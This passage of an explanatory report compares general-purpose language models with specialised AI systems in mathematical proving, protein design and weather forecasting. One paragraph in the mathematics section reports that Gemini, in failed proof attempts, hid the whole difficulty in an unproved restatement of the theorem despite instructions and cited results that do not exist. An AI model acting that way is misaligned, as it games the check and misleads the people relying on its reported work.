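If that explanation is right, practice mainly helps a model use what it has already learned from text. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) also supports the explanation. It found that training on ordinary chat requests, with a second network judging the replies, improved mathematics and programming almost as much as training on mathematics did. If training on chat can do this, a better mathematics score after playing poker is weak evidence that the model learned any mathematics from poker.

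In Cheng and colleagues' simple model of how this could happen, a language model first picks a strategy and then carries it out. Reinforcement learning makes the strategies that worked in training more likely and the rest less likely, and these preferences spread to similar problems. Suppose a model uses strategy A 50% of the time, B 30% and C 20%, and only A and B work on the training problems. In the extreme case, C disappears and A's share rises to 0.5 / 0.8, or 62.5%. The model then does better on new tasks that need A, without having learned anything new, but always fails on tasks that need C, where it used to succeed 20% of the time.

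Under this model, training can raise an AI's first-attempt score while reducing the number of problems it can solve in many attempts. Cheng and colleagues gave their AI models 1,024 attempts at each problem, which is close to the test that would help settle what reinforcement learning added to DeepSeek's R1. They found the predicted pattern more often than any other, especially in mathematics. But on BoxNet, a task unlike the training problems, training on mathematics raised Qwen's first-attempt score from 3.8% to 9.9%, and the share of problems it solved within 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%. Training had at least made some very rare successes much more common, which is valuable even if Qwen already had the necessary strategies.

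Some apparent gains come from recalling memorized answers rather than from better reasoning. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) examined why Qwen models improved at mathematics even when the rewards were meaningless. The main reason was that their pretraining data had included the test questions, and the training made them recall the answers. On a new test whose questions were not in the pretraining data, only correct rewards helped reliably. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found gains from incorrect rewards in Qwen3-8B but not in the Llama and OLMo models it tested. This is a reason for caution about SPIRAL, whose largest gains were on Qwen models.

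It doesn't explain every case of transfer, though. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) trained a model on logic problems and measured the effect on eight other tests. Rewarding correct answers improved the results, but rewarding answers at random or only for having the right format did not.

### Why benchmark scores rise together

Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, which people often cite as another kind of evidence for general ability. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared 17 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 means that two benchmarks rank the models identically. The median was 0.68 for benchmarks from different categories, not much below the 0.79 for those in the same category. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses this pattern to combine many benchmarks into a single scale. For each benchmark, Epoch AI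 fits an S-shaped curve that predicts a model's score from its position on the scale.

Statisticians look for a common factor with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that accounts for as much of the variation between models as possible. Take four imaginary models:

| Model | Mathematics | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 30 |
| B | 40 | 30 |
| C | 60 | 70 |
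| D | 80 | 70 |

The correlation r between the two columns is 0.89. When two tests are rescaled to have the same spread, the first principal component weights them equally and accounts for (1 + r) / 2 of the variation, which is 95% here. This is not enough to conclude that a single ability lies behind both scores.

But suppose each developer had one team working on mathematics and another on programming, with separate data, and richer developers spent more on both. The table would look the same. To tell the difference, we would have to train model B only on mathematics until it scored 60, then test its programming again. If its programming score also rose, there was transfer. If it stayed at 30, the two scores had risen together across models only because richer developers spent more on both. The component describes differences between finished models, and analyzing the table can't show what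 caused them.

Real models differ in size, data and computing power, and increasing any of these tends to raise many scores at once, as the scaling laws would lead us to expect. Epoch AI also warns that correlations between benchmarks look higher when they cover a long period of model releases, because models released years apart differ on almost any task. The same caution applies to *Game2Real-Bench* (2026), which found that models rank in much the same order on toy visual games as on real images. This makes the games a useful test, but it doesn't mean that training on the games would improve a model's understanding of photographs.

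Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applied the method to real scores and found that the first component accounted for about half the variation. That share may be somewhat inflated because the analysis filled in missing scores using models with similar results on other benchmarks. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found strong positive correlations among 14 benchmarks across 39 models. He compares them to the general factor that the psychologist Charles Spearman proposed to explain why people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others.

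Epoch AI distinguishes two explanations for why models that do well on one task tend to do well on others. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on unrelated tasks, so improving that ability improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and developers work on all of them because customers want them all. Epoch AI found a weak second component in benchmark scores, which slightly favours the contingent explanation. Models that scored high on this component, mostly versions of Claude, were good at carrying out tasks on a computer but less good at vision and advanced mathematics. Anthropic had concentrated on programming agents, and the benefit apparently didn't spread to everything else.

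### What a clean test would hold fixed

The controlled experiments show that reinforcement learning in one area can improve results in another or make them worse. They don't establish that games are better practice than mathematics or chat, or how much transfer to expect in the largest models. Most of the experiments used models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, far smaller than DeepSeek's R1.

To test cleanly whether training on games improves a model at another subject, researchers would start every run from the same model and match the number of training steps and the amount of text the model writes. They would compare training on games with training on the target subject, training on something unrelated, and training with random rewards. They would use the same prompts, worked examples and length limits before and after training, and test questions newer than the pretraining data. They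 would repeat each run several times, on models from more than one developer, and report results for both one attempt and many attempts per question.

GlyphBench comes closest to the full experiment. It compares three kinds of practice using one model and one training method, but it lacks repeated runs and a second family of models. Several laboratories could afford the full experiment. They would also need to include models that already reason well, because a gain that disappears after ordinary training in mathematics would do little to advance the field.

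## Mathematics: specialised provers against general-purpose models

Experiments on transfer have mostly used small models, so they can't show whether the best general-purpose models match systems built for one subject. Mathematics is the best subject for testing this, because researchers can give both kinds of system the same problems, a computer can check the proofs, and some papers report what each solution cost. The comparison still isn't fully controlled, because laboratories release new models every few months and rarely explain how they trained them.

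### Proofs that a computer can check

Specialised provers usually work in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. The user states a theorem as code and builds a proof from commands called tactics. After each tactic, Lean displays the goals that remain.

Suppose you want to prove that, for every whole number n, there is a prime larger than n. One tactic might define p as the smallest prime factor of n! + 1, where n! is the product of all the whole numbers from 1 to n. The remaining goals are to show that p is prime and that it is larger than n. The second is true because dividing n! + 1 by any number from 2 to n leaves a remainder of 1.

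Once no goals remain, a program at the core of Lean checks every step. A user can temporarily skip a step by writing "sorry" in its place, but the proof then counts as unfinished. Lean's checking gives a prover a quick and reliable test of success, as the rules of chess did for AlphaZero. Proofs can also draw on Mathlib, a large shared library of definitions and proved results written in Lean.

### How AlphaProof works

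AlphaProof, DeepMind's specialised prover, adapts AlphaZero's method to Lean. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) treats a proof as a one-player game in which the position is the set of remaining goals and each move is a tactic. The program loses one point for every tactic, so it learns to prefer short proofs.

The proof network, a transformer with 3 billion parameters, reads the goals, suggests tactics and estimates how many more tactics the proof will need. A tree search uses these outputs much as AlphaZero's search does, with two main changes. A chess position has a short list of legal moves, whereas a tactic can be almost any line of text, so the search works from a sample of the network's suggestions and draws more in promising parts of the tree.

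The other change deals with tactics that leave several goals, as in the prime number example. A proof must resolve every goal, so the search concentrates on the one it rates hardest. If one goal needs two more tactics and the other needs six, the program counts the position as six tactics from the end, not eight. This favours splitting problems into parts of similar difficulty.

The network first learned to predict about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text, then to imitate about 300,000 steps from human proofs in Mathlib. In the final stage, reinforcement learning, it attempted problems itself and learned from the proofs that Lean accepted.

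Reinforcement learning needed far more problems than people had written in Lean. AlphaZero can start every game from the same opening position, but a prover needs a new starting point for each theorem. Hubert and colleagues tuned a version of Gemini to translate about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean. Translating each problem repeatedly gave them about 80 million formal statements. Many of the translations were wrong, and on a sample of 50 Olympiad problems the translator succeeded 60% of the time. AlphaProof could still practise on the wrong translations, because each was a precise statement that it could try to prove or disprove.

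On the hardest problems, AlphaProof continues to train after it receives the question. Gemini writes hundreds of thousands of variants of the problem, such as simpler cases, generalisations and possible intermediate steps, and AlphaProof trains on these and the original. The table gives the share of problems AlphaProof solved with different amounts of computation, where a TPU-day is one chip working for a day. The Putnam is a contest for undergraduates, and the Olympiad problems exclude geometry.

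| Average computation per problem | Past Olympiad problems (%) | Putnam problems (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU-minutes, search only | 33.2 | 27.9 |
| 12 TPU-hours, search only | 43.7 | 39.4 |
| 50 TPU-days, with variants | 53.9 | 45.5 |
| 500 TPU-days, with variants | 58.3 | 56.1 |

In the last row, AlphaProof used 360,000 times as much computation as in the first and solved twice as many Putnam problems and about 1.8 times as many Olympiad problems. With variants, it solved about three-quarters of the Olympiad problems in number theory and algebra but only a fifth of those in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement.

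### Silver in 2024, gold in 2025

DeepMind tried AlphaProof on the six problems of the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, but used a second specialised system, AlphaGeometry 2, for the geometry problem because Mathlib didn't cover Olympiad geometry well. AlphaGeometry 2 pairs a language model, which suggests points and lines to add to a diagram, with a conventional program that works out what follows from them.

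Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reports that AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 together solved four problems and scored 28 points out of 42, a silver-medal score one point short of gold. AlphaProof solved three of the four, including the hardest problem of the contest, which only five of the 609 contestants solved. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems.

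AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 worked under easier conditions than the contestants in some ways. Experts translated the problems into Lean by hand, and AlphaProof took two to three days for each of its solutions, while contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours. AlphaGeometry 2 needed only 19 seconds after the translation.

The 2024 result is the best case for specialised provers, but a general-purpose model, Gemini, did a good part of the work. Gemini translated the training problems and wrote the variants. For problems that required an answer as well as a proof, it also proposed hundreds of candidate answers, most of which AlphaProof quickly refuted.

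In July 2025 Gemini Deep Think and an experimental OpenAI model each solved five of the six problems from that year's Olympiad and scored 35 points, enough for gold. They worked within the contestants' time limits, and they read the problems and wrote their proofs in ordinary language, so nobody had to translate anything into Lean. Human graders checked the proofs. When Hubert and colleagues published their paper on AlphaProof four months later, they still described the Olympiad as out of reach for language models, presumably because they had written that passage before July.

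OpenAI presented its system as a general reasoning model not built for the contest. Deep Think is less clearly general, because Google gave it extra training on mathematical problems and some general advice on Olympiad questions. Specialised provers had also improved. Harmonic's Aristotle combines a model tuned to write Lean proofs with tree search and reasoning in ordinary language. It also reached gold-medal level on the 2025 problems, according to *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026). General models had therefore surpassed AlphaProof's 2024 result within a year, but had only matched the best specialised prover of 2025.

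### AlphaEvolve and AlphaProof Nexus

Meanwhile, DeepMind was giving general models a larger role in its own mathematical systems. In AlphaEvolve, announced in 2025, Gemini rewrites a computer program, an automatic test scores each new version, and Gemini then improves the best ones. This method is better suited to problems where one answer can be slightly better than another, such as finding a faster way to multiply grids of numbers, than to proofs, which are either complete or not.

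*Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov et al., 2026) describes AlphaProof Nexus, a system that combines AlphaEvolve's approach with AlphaProof. The system has four versions, ranging from a basic one to a full one.

The basic agent is a simple loop in which Gemini 3.1 Pro writes part of a proof in Lean, reads the error messages and tries again. If the proof still has gaps when a session ends, Gemini adds a note of its findings, and the next session starts from there.

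The full system also lets Gemini send individual gaps in a proof to AlphaProof, and lets many copies of Gemini share a collection of partial proofs. Because Lean can't score an unfinished proof, a cheaper Gemini model ranks the partial proofs by how plausible, clear and novel they look. The system turns these rankings into Elo ratings, like those used in chess, and uses a formula related to AlphaZero's search rule to choose which partial proof to work on next.

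Tsoukalas and colleagues tested the full system on 353 open problems from a catalogue of questions by the mathematician Paul Erdős and his collaborators. Problem 125 concerns sums of two numbers, one written with only the digits 0 and 1 in base 3 and the other with only 0 and 1 in base 4. The question is whether such sums make up at least some fixed share of the whole numbers up to N, however large N gets. Gemini guessed that the answer was no and divided the proof into four goals. AlphaProof proved three but failed on the fourth. Gemini then broke that goal into smaller steps and revised them several times, and AlphaProof completed the proof.

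The full system solved 9 of the 353 problems, for a few hundred dollars each. Two of the nine had been open for 56 years. The system also proved 44 of 492 conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS).

Tsoukalas and colleagues then gave the nine Erdős problems to the simpler versions, and the basic agent solved all of them. The full system cost two to five times less on two of the harder problems but about twice as much on the others. Neither AlphaProof with tree search alone nor the basic agent on smaller Gemini models solved any of the nine. The strength of the general model evidently mattered more than the specialised prover.

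The comparison used only the nine problems that the full system had already solved, which favoured the full system. The basic agent could match that record but not beat it, even though it might have solved some of the other 344. But the basic agent had 100 attempts at each problem, while the full system had 10, though each of those used 10 copies of Gemini. Tsoukalas and colleagues had chosen the elaborate design because, when they planned the work, simple loops did poorly on contest problems. Language models then improved so much that most of the problems no longer needed that design.

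Adamczewski (2026), a researcher at Epoch AI, soon tried newer general models on the same OEIS conjectures in *OEIS OPEN*, giving each model a few standard tools and up to $50 per conjecture. Claude Opus 4.8 settled 30% of them, GPT-5.5 26% and Gemini 3.5 Flash 22%, compared with 9% for AlphaProof Nexus. The average cost per solution was similar, at around $10 or less. Claude and GPT-5.5 were two to three months newer than the Gemini model in AlphaProof Nexus, so better models may explain much of the gap. Adamczewski also didn't check whether the Lean statements matched the original conjectures, and wrong versions are probably easier to settle.

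### h1: a simple loop with the same model

To separate the model from the harness around it, researchers need to run different harnesses on the same model. Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026), in *h1*, a paper from Meta, did this for several systems. Their own harness, also called h1, works as follows:

1. The model edits a Lean file. After each edit, Lean returns any errors and the goals that remain. The model can also search Mathlib or test a fragment of a proof separately.
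2. When the model submits the file, another program checks that it proves the original statement, with no gaps or added assumptions.
3. If the proof fails this check, the model summarises its progress and mistakes, then continues from the same file with the summary.

The loop runs until a proof passes or the budget runs out. It doesn't specify how to divide up a proof or which approach to try.

With GPT-5.5, h1 solved 670 of 672 past Putnam problems. With GPT-5.6 Sol, it solved 90 of 100 algebra problems at or above the level of a doctoral qualifying exam. It also solved all six problems of the 2026 Olympiad, working from Lean versions, for about $8 each. Moalla and colleagues then tried h1 on 236 problems from a list of open conjectures, and it settled eight.

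AlphaProof's published results include solving 50 of 100 research conjectures that mathematicians had already settled. Running on DeepSeek V4 Flash, an inexpensive model that anyone can download, h1 matched that score with an estimated spending limit of less than 30 cents per problem, and solved 64 with a limit of $4.89. This is a large fall in price, but DeepSeek's model is also much newer than AlphaProof, and a specialised prover trained in 2026 might have done better.

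The fairest comparison used Gemini 3.1 Pro for every system. It covered five of the Erdős problems from the AlphaProof Nexus paper.

| System | Attempts per problem | Solve rate (%) | Average cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof Nexus, full system | 1 | 76 | $317 |
| AlphaProof Nexus, basic agent | 3 | 75.4 | $191 |
| h1 | 1 | 82.5 | $121 |

The costs exclude attempts that found no proof. When Moalla and colleagues included them, h1's average rose only to $138. A single long attempt with h1 therefore beat three shorter ones with the basic agent, perhaps because the model could switch approaches without losing what it had learned.

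However, the comparison covers only problems that all three systems had solved at least once, which excludes Erdős 125. Lean timed out on all 16 of h1's attempts at that problem, while the full AlphaProof Nexus solved it. Including it would lower h1's average from 82.5% to about 69%, and the full system would then be ahead if it solved Erdős 125 in more than about a third of its attempts. h1's lead in solve rate is therefore less certain than its cost advantage.

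Other comparisons using the same model had similar results. Goedel-Architect divides a theorem into a network of smaller results and assigns agents to prove them. It solved 597 Putnam problems in four attempts, at an estimated $1.47 per problem, while h1 solved 598 in one attempt, at $1.08. MerLean, which repeatedly breaks problems down, proved 10 of 23 doctoral-level theorems to h1's 9, but cost more than twice as much per solution. With the next version of Claude, h1 proved 13, though Moalla and colleagues accept that MerLean would probably have improved too.

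Moalla and colleagues regard these results as a case of the bitter lesson. The results are good evidence that elaborate harnesses are often unnecessary, but weaker evidence against specialised training, because the rival systems in these matched comparisons also ran on general models.

### What the harness still has to provide

Simple loops differ greatly in performance. With Gemini 3 Flash and a limit of $20 per problem, h1 solved 69 of 100 Putnam problems, while AxProverBase, another simple loop, solved 18. AxProverBase rewrites the whole proof after each round of feedback, whereas h1 makes small edits and gets the result of each one. Incorrect attempts to load part of Mathlib caused more than 40% of AxProverBase's failed compilations. That can't happen in h1, whose file already loads the whole library. When Moalla and colleagues removed h1's search and testing tools, its score fell from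 69 to 49.

Persistence also matters. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, solved 63 of the 100 algebra problems with Claude Opus 4.8. It solved 73 when given h1's instructions and Lean tools, and h1 itself solved 83 with the same model. Claude Code can stop when the model stops trying, but h1 starts another round. On six Erdős problems, one attempt with detailed instructions, including not to give up just because a problem is open, did better than six attempts with a one-line instruction.

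Much of the outcome therefore still depends on human design, but the work has moved from planning proofs to building a good interface. Brooks argued that human effort had shifted in a similar way in earlier systems. In h1, a general model uses tools specific to Lean. Moalla and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that models may eventually build better harnesses for themselves.

Some problems may also need more organisation than h1 provides, since it works on a single file. In September 2026, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, using about 10,000 agents that exchanged millions of messages over 88 hours.

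### The unit distance conjecture and the Riemann hypothesis

The first Erdős problem that AI solved on its own, with no earlier solution in the literature, took both a specialised prover and a general-purpose model. In January 2026, the prover Aristotle produced a Lean proof based on a response from GPT-5.2 Pro, according to *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026). Later that year, general-purpose models settled much better-known questions.

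One was the unit distance problem, which Erdős posed in 1946. If you place n points on a flat surface, how many pairs can be exactly one unit apart? Points in a line give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. A suitably scaled grid gives slightly more, about n^(1 + C/log log n), where C is a constant. The extra part of the exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows, and Erdős conjectured that it must do so for every arrangement.

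In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved the conjecture. For infinitely many values of n, the model's construction gives at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014. The proof uses deep results from algebraic number theory, which few people expected to matter for a question about points on a plane. Outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper explaining it.

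OpenAI described the model as a new general-purpose reasoning system. The company hadn't trained it specifically for mathematics, aimed it at this problem or built a harness to search through proof strategies. This is strong evidence for general models, because the solution connected two distant fields, which broad training should help a model do. But the model was working through a collection of Erdős problems at the time. As Adamczewski points out, announcements like this don't list every problem the AI attempted, so outsiders can't work out its success rate.

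The Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem from 1859, puts a tight limit on how far the number of primes below any given number can stray from a formula's estimate. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a researcher at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved it. In July he had presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an old problem about equations, and said he had found it using Claude Fable 5.

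Alpöge released the Riemann proof as about 17 million lines of code, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). The next day, the organisations behind Lean and Mathlib announced that they had "full confidence" that the proof is correct, according to Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026).

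Alpöge says he guided the search, starting from a simpler mathematical setting and moving to one where two ideas might work together. He credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof came from an expert working with a general model, while OpenAI's model solved the unit distance problem alone. We also can't tell how much of the result came from general ability and how much from special preparation for mathematics, because we don't have details of Claude's training or the harness around it.

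### How the roles changed

AlphaProof used Gemini in a supporting role in 2024, but by 2026 it had become an optional tool for Gemini. The strongest systems are now typically harnesses around general models, whether they write proofs in Lean or in ordinary language, as Aarhus University notes in an account of AlphaProof Nexus. On the delivery claim, specialised provers did lead in mathematics, but only for a short time.

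OpenAI reached the gold-medal standard in 2025 without DeepMind's AlphaProof and without writing its proofs in Lean, so AlphaProof wasn't necessary for the general models' success. It may still have sped up progress. It may have helped Gemini, and it contributed to tools that everyone can use. Hubert and colleagues wrote roughly 100 elementary theorems and some new tactics for the project, and many of their additions are now in Mathlib, which h1 and similar systems depend on. Adamczewski's benchmark reuses the conjectures that the AlphaProof Nexus team translated into Lean.

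The success of general models doesn't show that broad training alone is enough, because their training commonly includes mathematics problems whose solutions a program can check. OpenAI's model, by the company's description, wasn't built only for mathematics, but it may still have been trained on such problems. Nobody has tested how well a leading model would do without this training.

Lean has become more useful as the models have improved. Tsoukalas and colleagues examined failed attempts and found that Gemini often moved the whole difficulty into one unproved step that restated the theorem in slightly different words, even when they told it not to. In other cases, it relied on supposedly established results that didn't exist. A human reader might miss such gaps in a long argument, and nobody could check 17 million lines by reading them.

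But Lean can confirm only that a proof establishes the formal statement it was given. Using h1, Moalla and colleagues obtained a short disproof of a Lean version of the Poincaré conjecture, a claim about the shapes of spaces, because that version was missing a condition. Someone who understands the mathematics still has to check that the formal statement is the intended one.

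## Proteins, weather and board games: how specialised and general systems compare

General models have overtaken most specialised provers, but mathematics suits general models unusually well. Most mathematical knowledge is written down, and a computer can check a proof quickly. Protein designers have to test their designs in a laboratory, and forecasters have to wait for the weather to check their predictions. Specialised programs have stayed ahead in chess, even though a computer can check the result of a game quickly too.

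### How to design a protein that binds

Many medicines work by attaching to a protein in the body. A minibinder is a small protein designed to attach tightly to one chosen target. Designers usually work in five stages:

1. They choose the part of the target where the binder should attach.
2. They design the shape of the binder's backbone. RFdiffusion, a specialised system from 2023, does this by diffusion, the method AlphaFold 3 uses to place atoms.
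3. Another network chooses a sequence of amino acids that should fold into that shape.
4. A structure predictor checks whether the sequence is likely to fold and attach as planned, and the designers drop the weaker candidates.
5. A laboratory makes the remaining designs and measures whether they bind.

The hit rate is the share of designs that bind. The fourth stage is a cheap but unreliable substitute for laboratory testing, since many designs that pass it fail in the fifth. A general model could do some of these stages itself, as OpenAI has tried, or operate the specialised systems that already do them, as Anthropic has tried.

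### GPT-6 designs shapes with reasoning and code

OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published on 24 November 2026, describes general models that design proteins by reasoning and writing ordinary code. This is less strange than it sounds, because some protein shapes follow simple rules. In a helix, the commonest regular shape, each amino acid sits about 1.5 Å further along than the one before and is turned by about 100°. A short program can therefore draw the backbone from a formula, where i is the number of the amino acid and distances are in ångströms:

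x = 2.3 cos(100° × i), y = 2.3 sin(100° × i), z = 1.5 × i

Formulas like this are in textbooks, so a language model could have learned them without training on measured structures. Placing several helices against a target is much harder, but it is still partly a geometry problem.

One of OpenAI's examples is a protein designed to bind IL-7Rα, part of a receptor on immune cells. The model proposed two ways the proteins might fit together, then wrote and ran code to look for shapes and amino acids that would make them work, according to *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026) from the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网). Users can also request features in words, such as a certain number of helices or a particular amino acid buried where the proteins meet. OpenAI reports that its models follow such instructions almost perfectly.

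The protein company Onava made and tested 322 minibinders whose shapes GPT-6.2 had designed for five targets, and detected binding in 35 of them (10.9%). According to oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026), a Japanese news report, 18 of the 35 were for IL-17A, 8 for VEGF-A, 5 for PD-L1, 3 for IL-7Rα and 1 for TrkA. If Onava tested about the same number for each target, the hit rate was around 28% for IL-17A and under 7% for the other four together.

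RFdiffusion's developers reported a hit rate of 19% in 2023, also on five targets. OpenAI used three of the same targets, IL-7Rα, PD-L1 and TrkA, and GPT-6.2 got only 9 of its 35 hits on those three. Chance variation in which designs worked could change OpenAI's figure by only about three percentage points either way, so it doesn't explain the gap. But OpenAI points out that a hit rate depends heavily on how strictly designers screen their candidates and on what counts as binding. The laboratory results therefore favour RFdiffusion but don't prove that it is better.

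GPT-6.2 also didn't make these binders alone. Specialised models chose the amino acid sequences and screened the candidates, so it replaced RFdiffusion only in the second stage. This is consistent with OpenAI's statement that its models work "without calling specialized biology models to generate those designs", which another Japanese news site, らぼまる, quotes in *OpenAI、GPT-6が専用モデルなしでタンパク質構造と配列を設計できると発表* (2026). 凤凰网 argues that specialised models still handle the stages that decide success. That may understate the result, since a good sequence can't make up for a bad shape, but it is a fair objection to the preprint's subtitle, "Beyond Specialized Models".

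In a second set of experiments, GPT-6.2 redesigned the binding loop sequences of six nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments, and 128 of 182 versions (70%) bound their target. It also redesigned fragments of five antibodies used as medicines, and 179 of 272 (66%) still bound. These rates are much higher, but the task is easier because it starts from a molecule that already works. GPT-6.2 sometimes made large changes, and its sequences for VEGF-A binders typically differed from the original in half their positions.

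OpenAI also compared its models with specialised systems on a computer:

| Task | OpenAI's model (%) | Specialised system (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Build a protein around a fixed fragment (MotifBench) | 43.7 | 27.8 (RFdiffusion) |
| Design a protein with a given overall fold | 18.9 | 17.1 (Proteina) |
| Predict where a small molecule attaches | 93 | 50 (DiffDock-L) |

The MotifBench score comes from an internal research model that OpenAI hasn't released. GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion on that test. GPT-6.2 did achieve the small-molecule score, which looks like a decisive win, but oaoage notes that memorisation may have affected some of the benchmarks. A model could have memorised where a well-studied drug attaches from its training data. RFdiffusion and DiffDock-L are also no longer the strongest rivals available.

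OpenAI's models were still weak at AlphaFold's original task, predicting a whole protein structure from its sequence. This weakness also affects protein design, because a general model that can't predict structures well needs a specialised structure predictor to check its designs. Such a predictor is the nearest equivalent to Lean, which general models can use to check mathematical proofs.

### Claude runs the specialised models

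In August, Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) described a different approach. Anthropic gave Claude public protein-design models, chips to run them on, internet access and a prompt of about 30,000 tokens. Claude chose where on each target the designed proteins should attach, decided which models to combine, improved the candidates over several rounds and picked 30 designs per target. Staff approved requests for access and kept the computers running, but gave no scientific advice once the work began.

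Two outside companies tested Claude's designs. Claude succeeded on 14 of the 15 targets with usable results, and 354 of the 1,320 designs (about 27%) bound to their targets. Anthropic puts the typical hit rate in such projects at 10 to 15%.

| Model and setup | Hit rate (%) | Time allowed | Chip-hours allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, all targets in one session | 22.6 | 48 hours | 12,500 in total |
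| Mythos Preview, all targets in one session | 26.7 | 48 hours | 12,500 in total |
| Mythos Preview, one target per session | 35.1 | 24 hours per target | 2,500 per target |

The gap between the first two rows could easily be luck, because each model had only about 390 designs tested. The gain in the third row is harder to attribute to luck. Anthropic wanted to know whether concentrating on one target would help, but that setup also allowed nearly three times as many chip-hours per target and included two targets that the others didn't. The extra computation may account for much of the gain. If Claude used its full allowance, each confirmed binder took about 120 chip-hours when it worked on all the targets together and about 240 when it worked on them separately.

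Claude compared well with people on RBX1, a target for which the testing company Adaptyv Bio had run a public competition. Mythos Preview had a hit rate of 40%, against 3.7% for the entrants, and its top-ranked design bound more tightly than the winning one. Opus 4.8 also found binders for TNFα, an inflammatory signalling protein that several expert groups had struggled with. Mythos Preview, generally the stronger model, failed on TNFα, and Anthropic doesn't know why. Tests confirmed no binders among 90 designs for maltose-binding protein, which has a smooth surface with little to hold on to.

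Although four of OpenAI's five targets were also on Anthropic's list, the overall hit rates don't show that Claude designs proteins better than GPT-6.2, because Claude had specialised models for every stage and up to 12,500 hours of chip time or more to run them. Anthropic's experiment does suggest that a general model can operate such tools in place of an expert, a job that used to take weeks.

It is less clear how much of the success was due to Claude rather than the tools. Anthropic compared its hit rates with a public collection of earlier projects, many of which had other targets and probably less computing power. A better test would be to run the same specialised models in a fixed sequence on the same targets, with the same number of chip-hours and no general model making decisions. If that found nearly as many binders, Claude's contribution would mostly be saving an expert's time.

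### IsoDDE and the specialised frontier

Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company spun off from DeepMind, has continued the work begun with AlphaFold. In February 2026, it announced IsoDDE, a system that predicts how proteins and possible drugs fit together, how strongly they bind, and where on a protein a drug could attach.

AlphaFold 3 is less accurate on structures unlike those it trained on, which is a serious problem for anyone looking for a new kind of drug. The Runs N' Poses benchmark groups its test cases by how similar they are to the training data. In the least similar group, Isomorphic's IsoDDE was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3. On 334 antibodies bound to their targets, also chosen to be unfamiliar, IsoDDE produced 2.3 times as many highly accurate predictions as AlphaFold 3 and 19.8 times as many as Boltz-2, a leading open system. Isomorphic also reports that IsoDDE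 predicts binding strength better than physics-based simulations, which are slow and expensive.

These results weaken the argument that a narrow system can only repeat what is in its training data. In Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off’s exclusive new AI*, Mohammed AlQuraishi, a computational biologist at Columbia University, called IsoDDE "a major advance, on the scale of an AlphaFold4" and was most impressed by its performance on unfamiliar cases.

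He also complained that outsiders know nothing about how it works. Isomorphic has published results but not its method, so we can't tell whether the gains came from a better design, more computation or more data. Diego del Alamo of Takeda Pharmaceuticals noted that Isomorphic had tried hard to get access to drug companies' private structures. Gabriele Corso, who helped develop Boltz-2, doubts that private data was essential, because his team is still making progress with public data. If he is right, better specialised designs can still bring considerable gains, but if private data made the difference, a general model with the same data might have gained as much.

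IsoDDE and GPT-6.2 have not been compared on the same test. OpenAI's comparisons used public systems, and IsoDDE isn't public. Specialised systems clearly lead at predicting structures, but the best-supported choice for designing binders is currently a general model that directs specialised ones.

The distinction could also fade if developers trained general models directly on biological data. *AMix-2* (2026), from researchers at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and Tsinghua University, puts words and amino acids into a shared vocabulary, so a single model can both answer questions about proteins and design them. The model still needs a lot of protein data, but not a separate network for each task.

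### Weather forecasting

A conventional forecast starts from the current state of the atmosphere and uses the equations of physics to calculate what happens next. AI weather models learn to make this prediction from past weather. DeepMind's GraphCast, from 2023, takes the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago and predicts its state six hours from now. It then uses that prediction as input and repeats until it has a ten-day forecast, which takes about a minute on one chip.

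DeepMind has since built a model for tropical cyclones and released an experimental version in 2025. The company said it had trained the model on a reconstruction of past global weather and on records of nearly 5,000 cyclones. The model predicts many ways each storm could develop, so forecasters can see how uncertain its path is.

On average, the version DeepMind published in *Nature* in August 2026 forecasts three days ahead as well as earlier models did two days ahead, according to AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026). The US National Hurricane Center ranks it among its best tools. In *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (2026), the meteorologist Michael Lowry reported that, up to 6 September of the 2026 season, the model had predicted storms' paths more accurately than the centre's official forecasts, by as much as 30% at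 five days, and their strength about as well.

That record is remarkable because the centre's forecasters could consult DeepMind's model along with all their others, and they would have done better on average by copying its track. But the record covers only part of one season, and a few unusual storms can change a season's averages substantially. The comparison also doesn't measure how well forecasters decide when to warn people and how to explain the danger.

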